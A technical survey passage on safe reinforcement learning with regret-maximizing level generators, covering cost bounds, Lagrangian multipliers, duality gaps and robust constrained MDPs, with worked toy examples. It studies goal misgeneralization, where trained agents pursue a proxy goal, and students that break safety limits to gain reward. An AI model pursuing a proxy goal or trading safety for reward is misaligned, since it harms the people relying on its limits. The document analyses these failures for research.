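The theorem covers policies that exactly minimize worst-case regret, which trained students seldom do. A bound on the student's cost when some regret remains would be more useful. The bound below is an original derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem.

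Take one level, and let R and C be the student's expected return and expected cost there. Measure regret on the priced return R − λC, and suppose that the student's regret is at most ε. Suppose also that some safe policy has a cost of at most d and earns R_s. The safe policy's priced return is at least R_s − λd, and the comparator's is at least as high. The student falls short of the comparator by no more than ε, so

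R − λC ≥ R_s − λd − ε

and rearranging gives

C ≤ d + (ε + R − R_s)/λ

The student can exceed the budget by at most the sum of its remaining regret and the extra reward it earns over the safe policy, divided by the price λ. Suppose that λ is 20 on level B and the student crosses in one episode out of ten. Its expected reward is 1 and its expected cost is 0.1, so its priced return is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. Staying put earns 0, so the student's regret is 1. The bound is then (1 + 1 − 0)/20 = 0.1, which equals the student's expected cost. If we replaced the student's actual reward with the maximum possible reward on B, which is 10, the bound would weaken to 0.55.

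Even zero regret doesn't guarantee compliance. If λ is 5 on level B, crossing has a priced return of 5 and staying put has 0, so a student that always crosses has zero regret. The bound permits this because R − R_s is 10. The bound is weakest on trade-off levels, where breaking the limit increases return the most, and it doesn't apply to infeasible levels, where there is no safe policy from which to compute R_s. It also limits only expected cost, not the cost of each episode. A fixed price may also fail to select the best policy within the budget, a problem related to duality gaps in Lagrangian methods.

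Raising the penalty λ can bring the excess arbitrarily close to zero only if ε stays fixed.

### Hazards the student cannot see

In this example, two levels look the same to the student. In each, the student must go left or right and cannot wait, and both paths lead to a goal with a reward of 10. One level has a hazard on the left path and the other has it on the right. Each violation incurs a fixed penalty P.

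Each level is feasible on its own, since a policy made for it would take the clear path and earn 10. But the student must use the same policy on both. If it goes left with probability q, its regret is qP on the level with the left-hand hazard and (1 − q)P on the other. The larger of these is smallest when q is one half. Minimax regret is then P/2, and the student runs into the hazard in half of all episodes, however large the fine P is.

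The theorem doesn't apply because no single policy succeeds on both levels. The bound on cost still holds, with P as the penalty and the share of violating episodes as the cost. The student and the safe policy collect the same reward, so the bound is the regret divided by the penalty, (P/2)/P, which is one half. Regret grows in proportion to the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't lower the bound.

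If the student can also wait, for a return of 0, then waiting has a regret of 10 on both levels, because the comparator for each level knows which path is clear. Guessing has a regret of P/2, so once P exceeds 20, waiting has the lower regret and the violations stop. A large fine works here because the student has a safe action to take when it doesn't know where the hazard is. For a robot, that action might be stopping or handing over control. If the designer leaves such an action out, a larger fine cannot make up for it.

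### Regret that training cannot remove

Waiting stops the violations, but the regret of 10 is irreducible, like the regret in Lava World that came from a goal the student couldn't see. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that irreducible regret can stop useful training.

Beukman and colleagues illustrate a problem they call regret stagnation with two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal at the left end of the crossbar and one with it at the right. The student cannot tell them apart. It earns 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing averages 0 and has a regret of 1. The generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and regret cannot exceed 0.9. An ideal regret-maximizing generator ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze. The student then stops improving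 on ordinary mazes, although it could learn to solve them without doing any worse on the T-mazes.

Minimax regret doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the largest regret. Any policy counts as minimax-regret if its regret on every other level doesn't exceed the irreducible amount. A minimax-regret student can therefore be unsafe even where the hazard is in plain view. For example, if the set contains level B and the two hidden-hazard levels, without the option to wait, and the fine is 30, the hidden hazards have an irreducible regret of 15. On B, where the hazard is visible, always crossing would have a regret of 20, so a student that crosses in three out of four episodes has a regret of 15 and still counts as minimax-regret. The generator can't increase regret by showing this student level B instead of the hidden hazards. With the option to wait, the irreducible regret drops to 10,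 which still allows crossing on B in half of all episodes.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to play the game in rounds. The first round finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy. Each later round removes the levels the generator has already used and fixes the student's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can arise on them. The student then minimizes its worst regret on the remaining levels, changing its behaviour only in situations that the earlier levels never produce. The rounds continue until the generator has used every level. They prove that the final policy is still a minimax-regret policy, that regret on earlier levels does not change, and that no round increases the worst regret on the remaining levels.

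In the example, a second round would train the student on B, which the student can tell apart from the hidden-hazard levels, and reduce the crossing rate on B to zero. It would not reduce the violations on the hidden-hazard levels or change a choice that the first round has fixed. If a later level begins with the same observations as an earlier one, the student has to act as it did before until an observation distinguishes the two.

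An algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) approximates this procedure with several stores of levels, filled one after another. Beukman and colleagues compared it with the version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels, and gave both the exact regret of every level:

- With T-mazes and ordinary mazes on offer, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unfamiliar ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set.
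- In another maze task, the generator could blindfold the student. PLR chose blindfolded levels almost every time. Its student still solved many of the test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi's.
- In a guessing game, one of 64 levers was correct, and the generator could reveal it or hide it. Rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. Both methods did no better than chance on hidden levers, at about 1 in 64. ReMiDi was perfect when the answer was visible, while PLR failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels.
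- Simulated robots had to walk despite disturbances, or else guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. On undisturbed walking, the four-legged "ant" trained with ReMiDi scored 257, against −50 with PLR.

These experiments had a generator, a student and exact regret, but no separate cost or safety limit. The penalties for wrong guesses resemble fines, but nobody measured violations themselves. Beukman and colleagues also designed the tasks to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that crude estimates of regret don't track the irreducible part closely, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires information about which observation sequences are possible on each level. This could be computed for these small tasks but would be hard to obtain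 for a realistic simulator.

### Rare hazards and the wrong goal

Minimax regret has a clear advantage when dangerous levels are rare. A student trained to maximize average return can ignore these levels and lose little return, whereas a regret-maximizing generator searches for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this advantage for a related failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

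In the paper's main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always runs to the corner does well on most training levels but badly when the cheese is elsewhere. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, while the true goal is to reach the cheese. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does substantially worse on the true goal than the best policy does.

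The paper proves one result for each way of training. Both results allow for imperfect training by assuming it stops within ε of the best achievable value.

Suppose a student is trained on average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that training could accept pursues the proxy goal on every level. For instance, if 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which training might not correct. After deployment, its loss grows with the share of distinguishing levels. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and an actual student might still learn the right goal.

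Every policy that minimax regret training could accept earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same set. The policy's regret on a mix cannot exceed its worst-case regret, which is within ε of the smallest achievable. If the student can see everything relevant about the level, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a single policy can act optimally on each level it recognizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only these policies come within ε of the best return on every mix. If the generator falls short of the maximum regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

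Hidden information weakens the guarantee further, by the irreducible regret of the worst mix of levels minus that of the mix the student meets after training. If the set contains the two hidden-hazard levels without waiting, and the fine is 30, this difference is 15 for a student deployed on levels where it can see every hazard. The same slack allowed the student to cross on B.

### Whether safety is part of the goal

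These results carry over to safety if the designer includes safety in the objective. Let the true goal be reward minus weighted cost, and the proxy goal be reward alone. The two goals call for the same behaviour on levels with no hazard near the best route. If hazards are rare, a student trained on average performance across levels may learn the proxy goal and ignore them. Minimax regret rules this out, up to ε, when the student can see the hazards. The guarantee holds on each level because a mix of levels may consist of a single level. The bound on cost then limits how far the student can exceed the budget on any level where a safe policy exists.

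If the reward leaves out cost, the same theorem works against safety, because a student within 1 point of the best return on level B has to cross in at least nine episodes out of ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the training signal reliably favours the true goal on distinguishing levels, but they add that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

### How regret-based training did in practice

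The experiments used three small maze worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. The first world was the corner task. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels, so a student that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time gathering them.

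Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with PLR and ACCEL. They gave the regret-based methods either the exact best return for each level or an estimate from the highest return seen so far. The results broadly followed the theory:

- Domain randomization learned the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.
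- In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.
- ACCEL with exact regret learned the right goal in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.
- With estimated regret, ACCEL failed in the key task and did worse than domain randomization. A student rarely achieves a high return there by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate missed much of the regret.

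Longer training helped domain randomization only a little. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, 1,500 million steps were not enough to match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Generators that minimized return did badly in a different way. In the corner task, about 80% of the levels they stored had cheese the mouse could not reach.

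The theorem also assumes that the generator can reach every level in the set. If the generator cannot place a particular kind of hazard, it cannot prepare the student for that hazard. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could not produce any when the training mix had none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, students trained with ACCEL learned the right goal even without distinguishing levels in the mix.

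These tests combined a generator with a student but had no cost signal or budget. They support the claim that regret can reveal rare levels where the student's behaviour is wrong as measured by the reward. A comparable test for safety would need rare hazards, a penalty for them in the reward, and a separate count of violations.

### Whether training reaches the guaranteed policy

All the guarantees so far describe a policy that training may never find. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's student plays a minimax-regret policy if the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and if the antagonist and generator also cannot gain by changing theirs together. Without this coordination, an equilibrium guarantees only that the student scores at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is no evidence of safety on hard levels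 where both may crash. Two variants of PAIRED without a fixed antagonist, and so without this coordination, did worse in the maze experiments.

Monette and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach such an equilibrium. The student and the generator are both neural networks, and the payoff has multiple local optima in each network's parameters, so the standard minimax theorem does not apply. Each network's updates can also undo the other's.

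Their alternative replaces the generator network with a probability for each level in a fixed, finite set. The generator raises the probabilities of levels with high regret and receives a small bonus for spreading its choices, which gives it a unique best response to any student. The generator also learns much faster than the student. Under these conditions, Monette and colleagues prove the first convergence guarantee in this area. They show that training finds a policy at which the slope of the worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen tolerance, within a number of steps they can bound.

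A near-zero slope is much weaker than minimal regret. It means that small changes to the network would barely improve the worst case, but a very different policy might still be far better. The violation bound requires a value for regret, which the convergence theorem doesn't provide. The guarantee also applies to the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last.

The proof assumes that the student takes every available action with at least some minimum probability. If one wrong step leads into a hazard, the student will occasionally take that step, so it cannot meet a budget of zero exactly. The designer could remove the randomness after training, but the theorem doesn't cover the resulting policy.

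The version that Monette and colleagues tested also departs from the theory in that it usually replaces low-scoring levels during training and often scores levels by a form of learnability, for which they have no convergence proof. It beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In small mazes, where exact regret was available, students trained on regret did best by a wide margin on the hardest solvable levels. The tests again included no cost signal or safety limit.

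Adding a Lagrangian constraint would move training further from the setting the convergence theorem covers. The theorem assumes that the payoff for a given student and level stays fixed, but a multiplier that rises and falls with the student's constraint cost changes that payoff while the student and the generator are still learning.

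## Constrained and Lagrangian formulations

The designer can set a cost limit and let a Lagrangian method adjust the penalty weight, instead of fixing the weight in advance. When a generator chooses the levels, the designer must also decide whether the limit applies to the student, the comparator, the generator or any combination of them.

### Three places for a constraint

If the budget binds the student, training solves this problem on the levels that the generator supplies:

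maximize the average of R(π, θ), subject to C(π, θ) ≤ d on each level

The generator's score stays the same, so a student that obeys the budget still has a regret of 10 on levels B and C.

If the budget binds the comparator, the definition of regret changes:

R_safe(θ) = [highest R(π′, θ) among policies π′ with C(π′, θ) ≤ d]

constrained regret(π, θ) = R_safe(θ) − R(π, θ)

If the budget binds the generator, it restricts which levels the generator may build:

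choose θ to maximize regret(π, θ), subject to a condition on θ

The condition might require that some policy can meet the budget on θ, which rules out level C. It might instead cap the current student's cost on θ, which reduces harm during training but also excludes the levels where the student most needs practice. ScenePilot generates driving scenarios under a constraint at each step. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) presents Safe Curriculum Generation, which considers safety when ordering levels.

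The usual game contains none of these constraints. In the version of Mediratta and colleagues, the comparator is a second policy, π_B, which the game picks together with the level:

min over π_A, max over pairs (θ, π_B), of R(π_B, θ) − R(π_A, θ)

A budget for the comparator would limit the maximum to pairs with C(π_B, θ) ≤ d. In PAIRED, the antagonist would then have to learn under the same limit as the student, and would sometimes break it while learning. Because PAIRED estimates regret from the antagonist's best episode, a single crossing on level B would raise the estimate for a cautious student from 0 to 10. With a budget of 0, the designer could discard every episode that contains a violation. Replay methods that rely on the student's own best return would need the same filter.

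### Regret against a safe comparator

With a budget of 0, constrained regret takes these values on the example levels:

| Level | Best safe return | Cautious student | Reckless student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| B (trade-off) | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| C (infeasible) | none exists | undefined | undefined |

The cautious student no longer has any regret on B, so the generator has no incentive to keep sending it there. But the reckless student's regret is negative, so breaking the limit counts as success. A generator that maximizes regret therefore avoids the levels where the student violates the limit, while a student that minimizes regret crosses the hazard wherever that increases its return.

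Constrained regret therefore works only if a separate mechanism keeps the student within budget. If the comparator is exact, negative constrained regret on a level means the student exceeded the budget there, because the comparator could have used any policy that stays within it, including the student's own. But a student can also exceed the budget and have positive constrained regret. On level A, a student that enters the hazard and never reaches the goal has a constrained regret of 8, the same as a student that stays put.

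A budget above 0 lets the comparator incur some cost. If d is 0.2, the best policy on B crosses in one episode out of five and earns 2 on average. A student that never crosses then has a constrained regret of 2. This time the generator should return to B, because the student could earn more without exceeding the budget.

The formula is undefined on level C because no policy qualifies as a comparator. Software will still produce a number, perhaps from the least bad policy it found, and the designer may not notice that the number is meaningless.

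### Scoring excess cost before regret

A two-part score avoids treating violations as success. The generator ranks levels by the student's cost above budget, max(0, C(π, θ) − d), and breaks ties by constrained regret. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* offers a precedent for this separation. It compares a learner's reward with that of the best policy within budget and tracks cost above budget separately, but it concerns learning in one environment and has no generator.

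The excess must not fall below zero, or safe levels could offset dangerous ones. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) makes the same point about episodes, with the example that a car avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's crash.

The reckless student now has an excess of 1 on A and B and 2 on C, so the generator returns to the levels where the student breaks the limit. The cautious student has an excess of 0 on A and B but 1 on C, where it cannot do any better, so the generator would keep sending it to C forever.

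To prevent this, let m(θ) be the lowest cost any policy can achieve on the level, and let the allowed cost be the larger of d and m(θ). The score counts only cost above that amount, and the comparator is the best policy that stays within it. On C the allowed cost is 1, and the comparator stays put. Each pair below gives the excess cost and then the regret:

| Level | Allowed cost | Cautious student | Reckless student |
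|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −2) |
| B | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −10) |
| C | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, −10) |

The cautious student has nothing left to learn on any level. The reckless student has a positive excess on all three, including C, where it can still learn to do less harm. The designer should ignore the regret wherever the excess is positive, because there it only measures how much the student gained by violating the constraint.

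The score is an original construction and has not been tested. It would require a lot of computation, since finding m(θ) means training a policy to minimize cost on every level. A strict ranking would also be sensitive to noise, because an estimated excess of 0.001 would outrank a regret of 10. A practical version would need a tolerance.

### Pricing cost with a multiplier

The Lagrangian version replaces the ranking with a price:

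priced regret(π, θ) = [highest R(π′, θ) − λC(π′, θ) that any policy π′ can reach] − [R(π, θ) − λC(π, θ)]

The budget drops out, because the term λd appears on both sides of the subtraction. It still matters because it drives λ, and the generator's scores depend on the current price:

| λ | Cautious: A | B | C | Reckless: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
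| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Crossing on B or C gains 10 and adds one unit of cost, so the generator's choices change at λ = 10. Below that value, it sends a cautious student to B and C to practise crossing. Above it, the cautious student has no regret anywhere, and the generator sends a reckless student first to A, where a safe detour would still earn 8. That seems a sensible place to start. Regret calculated with the λ penalty is also defined on C and is never negative.

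However, λ usually starts near zero and takes time to rise. Suppose each update of λ adds 0.05 times the excess cost. If the generator shows only level B and the student always crosses, λ needs 200 updates to reach 10. Until then, the student reduces regret by crossing more reliably. Starting λ above 10 would avoid this early training in the wrong behaviour, but the designer rarely knows in advance the value of λ at which the optimal behaviour switches.

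Changes in λ also make stored scores obsolete. A replay method that records a score of 5 for the cautious student on level B when λ is 5 will keep replaying the level after λ reaches 15, when the true score is 0. To avoid this, the method would have to store return and cost separately and recompute the score whenever λ changes.

Lagrangian methods have a reasonable record on tasks without a regret-maximizing generator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, reports that in the Safety Gym benchmark they kept costs within limits more consistently than Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that restricts how far each update can change the policy. Safety Gym tests a student with a cost and a budget, but no generator counteracts the multiplier.

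### When the multiplier runs away

On an infeasible level, the multiplier λ can grow without bound even when the student behaves as safely as the level permits. Suppose the budget is 0, the generator shows only level C, and the student stays put. The student's cost is 1, the lowest possible on that level, so every update adds 0.05 to λ. Starting from zero, λ reaches 10 after 200 updates and 1,000 after 20,000.

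With a budget of 0, λ never falls, because cost cannot be negative. A few infeasible levels early in training therefore raise λ permanently. With a positive budget, whether λ rises or falls depends on how often the generator chooses C. If d is 0.2 and a cautious student incurs no cost on other levels, λ keeps rising when C makes up more than a fifth of the levels and falls when it makes up less.

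A very large multiplier λ can eliminate useful behaviour that the budget permits. Suppose the safe route on A earns a return of 8 and carries a 10% risk of one unit of cost. Its expected cost of 0.1 is within a budget of 0.2. But its penalized return is 8 − 0.1λ, so once λ exceeds 80 the student does better by staying put and earning nothing.

The generator's scores change too. When λ is 1,000, a student that still crosses in 1% of episodes, perhaps through random exploration, has a regret of about 10 on all three levels, including the penalty. A student that stays put on level A because it never found the safe route has a regret of only 8, so the generator would rank the occasional crossings higher.

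One remedy is to cap λ at a value suggested by theory. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) prove that the best multiplier is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)) if rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin of ζ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the cap is 200 for a margin of 1 and 2,000 for a margin of 0.1. Their algorithm never lets λ exceed the cap.

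The theorem gives no cap on an infeasible level, because no policy there has any margin. It also gives none when the budget is 0, because no policy can have a cost below 0, yet a multiplier just above 10 is enough on level B. The theory of Lagrangian methods commonly assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, which is known as Slater's condition. *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* warns that this assumption can lead to bounds too loose to be meaningful.

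A designer can also create a margin by starting with a looser budget. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) does this and tightens the budget as the agent improves. Its curriculum changes the budget and does not generate levels. On level C, a temporary budget above 1 would stop the runaway, but only until the budget dropped below 1 again.

One experiment in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a different update rule, in which λ rises by 0.01 after an episode that violates the constraint and falls by 0.01 after any other. Occasional infeasible levels cannot drive λ up indefinitely, because it rises on average only when more than half of all episodes violate the constraint. This also makes the rule lenient, since λ falls on average even if 40% of episodes are unsafe. The experiment changed the costs on a schedule and did not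 use a regret-maximizing generator.

### One multiplier or one for each level

A single multiplier enforces a limit on average cost. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models inside a learned simulator, raises one multiplier when the average cost of a batch exceeds the budget. Its objective combines reward and cost but does not include regret.

A single Lagrange multiplier shared across levels lets the student exceed the budget where violations increase return the most. Suppose the generator shows A and B equally often and the average budget is 0.2. Crossing adds 2 to the return per unit of cost on A and 10 on B. The best policy never crosses on A and crosses on B in 40% of episodes. Its return is 8 on A and 4 on B. Its average cost is 0.2, but its cost on B, the trade-off level, is 0.4, twice the budget.

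With a separate multiplier for each level, the student crosses in 20% of episodes on both levels. The multiplier settles at 2 on A, where the return is 8.4, and at 10 on B, where the return is 2. Enforcing the limit on every level lowers the average return from 6 to 5.2.

Separate multipliers also keep the runaway multiplier on C from raising the one on A, but it still affects the generator. If λ reaches 1,000 on C and stays near 10 on B, a student that slips in 1% of episodes has a penalized regret of 9.9 on C and almost none on B. The generator then chooses C again, the student unavoidably violates the constraint again, and λ on C rises further.

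In practice, a generator that builds a new level each time also visits each level too briefly for its multiplier to adjust. Replay methods return to stored levels and could store a multiplier with each one. ACCEL could let an edited level inherit its parent's multiplier, although adding one wall can turn a safe level into an infeasible one. A neural network could also predict λ from θ, but its errors would make the safety limit too loosely or too strictly enforced.

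### Limits that must hold in every environment

Researchers have studied strict limits over many environments under the name of robust constrained MDPs. The problem contains a set of possible environments, and the policy must do well in the worst of them. In the notation used for levels:

maximize [lowest R(π, θ) over all θ in the set], subject to [highest C(π, θ) over all θ in the set] ≤ d

The objective uses the lowest return, whereas a regret-maximizing generator would use the largest regret. The constraint applies the limit to each level separately, so the problem has no solution if even one level is infeasible.

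The environment with the lowest return need not be the one with the highest cost. For example, a delivery robot might have a cost budget of 0. On carpet it moves slowly and earns a return of 2 at no cost. On a polished floor it earns a return of 10 but slides into furniture, at a cost of 3.

The usual Lagrangian shortcut of training on the modified reward r − λc therefore fails, because it needs return and cost to come from the same environment. In the robust problem with λ = 1, the worst return minus λ times the worst cost is 2 − 3 = −1. No single floor produces this value, since R − λC is 2 on carpet and 7 on the polished floor. A generator that minimizes R − λC would choose carpet, and the student would not encounter the collisions. To find both the low return and the high cost, the generator would have to search for them separately.

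### The duality gap

In the original problem, we choose a policy first and then evaluate it against the least favorable multiplier. Lagrangian methods reverse the order by finding the best policy for each multiplier and then choosing the multiplier. In an ordinary constrained MDP with a strictly safe policy, both orders give the same value, so the duality gap is zero. Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the standard proof fails for robust problems. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) then gave a counterexample in which the values differ, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

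Their example has two states, which we can call work and maintenance. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at work and must collect a minimum amount of a second signal, which it gets only in maintenance. At work, it can stay or try to leave for maintenance. An attempt fails with probability p, which an adversary can set anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. After one step of maintenance, the agent returns to work. A low p is worst for reward, because more attempts succeed and take the agent away from work, while a high p is worst for the maintenance requirement.

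Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, with a discount factor of 0.5. But no policy in this example can guarantee more than 2/9 of the maintenance signal, so a requirement of 1 is infeasible. With a requirement of 0.1, there is a small gap. The best policy attempts maintenance on about 42% of its steps at work and has a worst-case return of 1.727, while the Lagrangian value is 1.755.

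At the critical multiplier, about 2.45, two policies tie for the highest Lagrangian score. One never attempts maintenance, earning 2 and violating the requirement. The other attempts it at every opportunity and earns only 1.45, while collecting more than twice the required amount. The correct policy has a lower Lagrangian score than either, so a Lagrangian method could alternate between violating the constraint and being too cautious, even though the gap is small.

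Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), by Ma and colleagues, avoids multipliers. At each step, it evaluates the current policy's worst-case return and cost. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, the next update only reduces that cost. If the policy is within its limits but earns less than the best acceptable policy so far, the update only raises return. If it passes both tests, RRPO stores the policy and raises the target return. This design leaves no multiplier to grow without bound, but on an infeasible set every update would try to reduce cost.

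They tested RRPO on three tasks:

- In a small grid, a short path ran close to obstacles and a longer one avoided them. A comparison method that ignored uncertainty learned the short path, which could break the cost limit when moves became slippery. RRPO learned the longer one.
- In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the constraint penalized high speed. When the experimenters increased gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than the comparison method.
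- On a simulated two-legged cheetah with an energy limit, a robust method without constraints earned the most but broke the limit. Among the methods that respected it, RRPO earned more than a Lagrangian one.

These experiments included costs, limits and uncertain environments, but not a regret-maximizing generator. The convergence guarantee also fits generated levels poorly. It leaves an error proportional to the largest difference between the environments' transition probabilities, a term that Ma and colleagues added after reviewers' comments exposed a mistake in the proof. Two mazes that differ by one wall have the maximum difference, because the wall always blocks a move that always succeeds without it.

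### Conflicting gradients and a target return

A Lagrangian method can also fail when the multiplier is correct. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with two environments and two actions. The objective is worst in one environment and the constraint is worst in the other. Starting from a policy that always takes the second action, a small shift towards the first improves the objective in one environment and worsens the constraint in the other by the same amount. The two gradients cancel, so training stops, although a policy that always takes the first action would have a better Lagrangian score. With a slight change to the example, training that starts from nearby policies also converges to this stopping point.

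Their alternative, called the epigraph form, turns the objective into another constraint. In terms of return, the designer sets a target y and looks for a policy whose worst return is at least y and whose worst cost is at most d. The designer raises the target if such a policy exists and lowers it otherwise. On level A, with a budget of 0, a search between 0 and 10 would accept 5 and 7.5, reject 8.75, and converge to 8. On level C, it would reject every target.

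For each target, training reduces the larger of the shortfall in return and the excess cost. Each update follows only one gradient, so the two gradients cannot cancel each other. Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with five constraints, without a generator that adapted the environments to the learner. The method quickly found policies that satisfied the limits and had low objective costs, while Lagrangian methods failed to find acceptable policies in some settings.

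The paper originally claimed the first guarantee of a near-optimal policy for robust constrained MDPs, but an erratum now withdraws that claim. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that gradient methods can get stuck even without a separate constraint. In their example with two environments, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but small gradient steps from the worse policy never leave its neighbourhood. Conflicts between environments remain even if reward and constraint gradients are kept separate. The epigraph form still restates the problem correctly, but the search for a policy at each target can fail.

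They also prove that finding a near-optimal robust constrained policy is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, though many cases may be easy. The difficulty remains when regret replaces return. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard for a standard class of robust problems, even without a safety constraint.

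Gradient methods work under certain conditions, such as when each policy has a unique worst environment and every state can occur at the start. A penalty on the adversary's choices can make the worst environment unique. Monette and colleagues similarly give the generator a bonus for spreading its choices, but their generator picks a mixture of levels, which the new theorem does not cover.

### An adversary that acts during the episode

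*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies an adversary that acts at every step, much as the generator in the hopper experiments applied torques while the student moved. The next state depends on the agent's action, the adversary's action and random noise. In one example, a car merges into traffic, and other drivers may speed up or block the lane in response.

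The agent must maximize its worst-case return while keeping a safety score U at or above a threshold b against every adversary. Because different adversaries may be worst for reward and for safety, Ganguly and colleagues reject the usual Lagrangian method. They solve a substitute problem with a fixed price:

max over policies, min over adversaries, of R − λ × max(0, b − U)

The penalty applies only to a shortfall in safety, so a surplus earns no credit. A single adversary again covers both reward and safety, so λ must be large enough to direct it towards violations. In the floor example, the adversary would choose the polished floor only if λ exceeded 8/3.

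The RHC-UCRL algorithm learns a model of the environment and tracks the model's uncertainty. In each episode, it chooses the agent's policy using the most favourable predictions consistent with the data, and the adversary's policy using the least favourable. It then runs the two policies together and updates the model with the results.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, small changes in state or action must have limited effects on what happens next, and the noise must rarely be extreme. Second, the model's uncertainty ranges must contain the true dynamics with high probability. Third, the policies, reward, safety score and model's uncertainty must vary smoothly. The agent knows the reward and safety functions in advance, and every episode starts from the same state.

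Under these assumptions, total regret and total violation after T episodes both grow no faster than

β^H × K^H × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

up to further constants. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, β is the width of the uncertainty ranges, K depends on the smoothness assumptions, and Γ measures how hard the environment is to learn. If β^H × √Γ grows more slowly than √T, the average violation per episode goes to zero.

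The regret in this theorem is the agent's total shortfall across training episodes relative to the best robust policy, not the score that a generator maximizes. Safe episodes do not offset violations in the total violation, but the total includes only violations under the adversary that the algorithm chose in each episode, so a different adversary might cause violations that the bound does not cover.

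The bound also grows exponentially with episode length. K is always above 1, and even at 1.1 the factor K^H is about 5 × 10²⁰ for an episode of 500 steps, the maximum length in the paper's CartPole test. The theorem guarantees eventual improvement but gives no useful limit on violations in that experiment. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* obtains bounds that grow with the square root of the number of episodes, without needing a strictly safe policy, but for a problem where the constraints change over time.

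In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart while an adaptive adversary disturbs the speeds of both. Cost measures the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 30. RHC-UCRL approached a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the limit. Without the safety constraint, it earned slightly less and exceeded the limit from about episode 1,000 onwards. When the task was to hold a pendulum upright, the unconstrained version earned more but remained unsafe throughout the evaluation, while RHC-UCRL stayed within its limit. The adversary's objective in these tests was to lower the agent's penalized return, which did not discourage it from creating situations that no policy could handle.

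### The closest published methods

Searches of arXiv and the web in December 2026 found no published method that puts a cost constraint inside a regret-maximizing generator. The searches were limited, so one may exist.

The closest match is *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which adapts PAIRED to build practice websites. Its generator is rewarded for regret but has a design budget that depends on the better agent's performance. An extra term encourages the generator to skip design steps and build simpler pages when the agents are failing, and to add more elements when they succeed. The budget limits a website's complexity, not harm, so a small but dangerous level would easily satisfy it.

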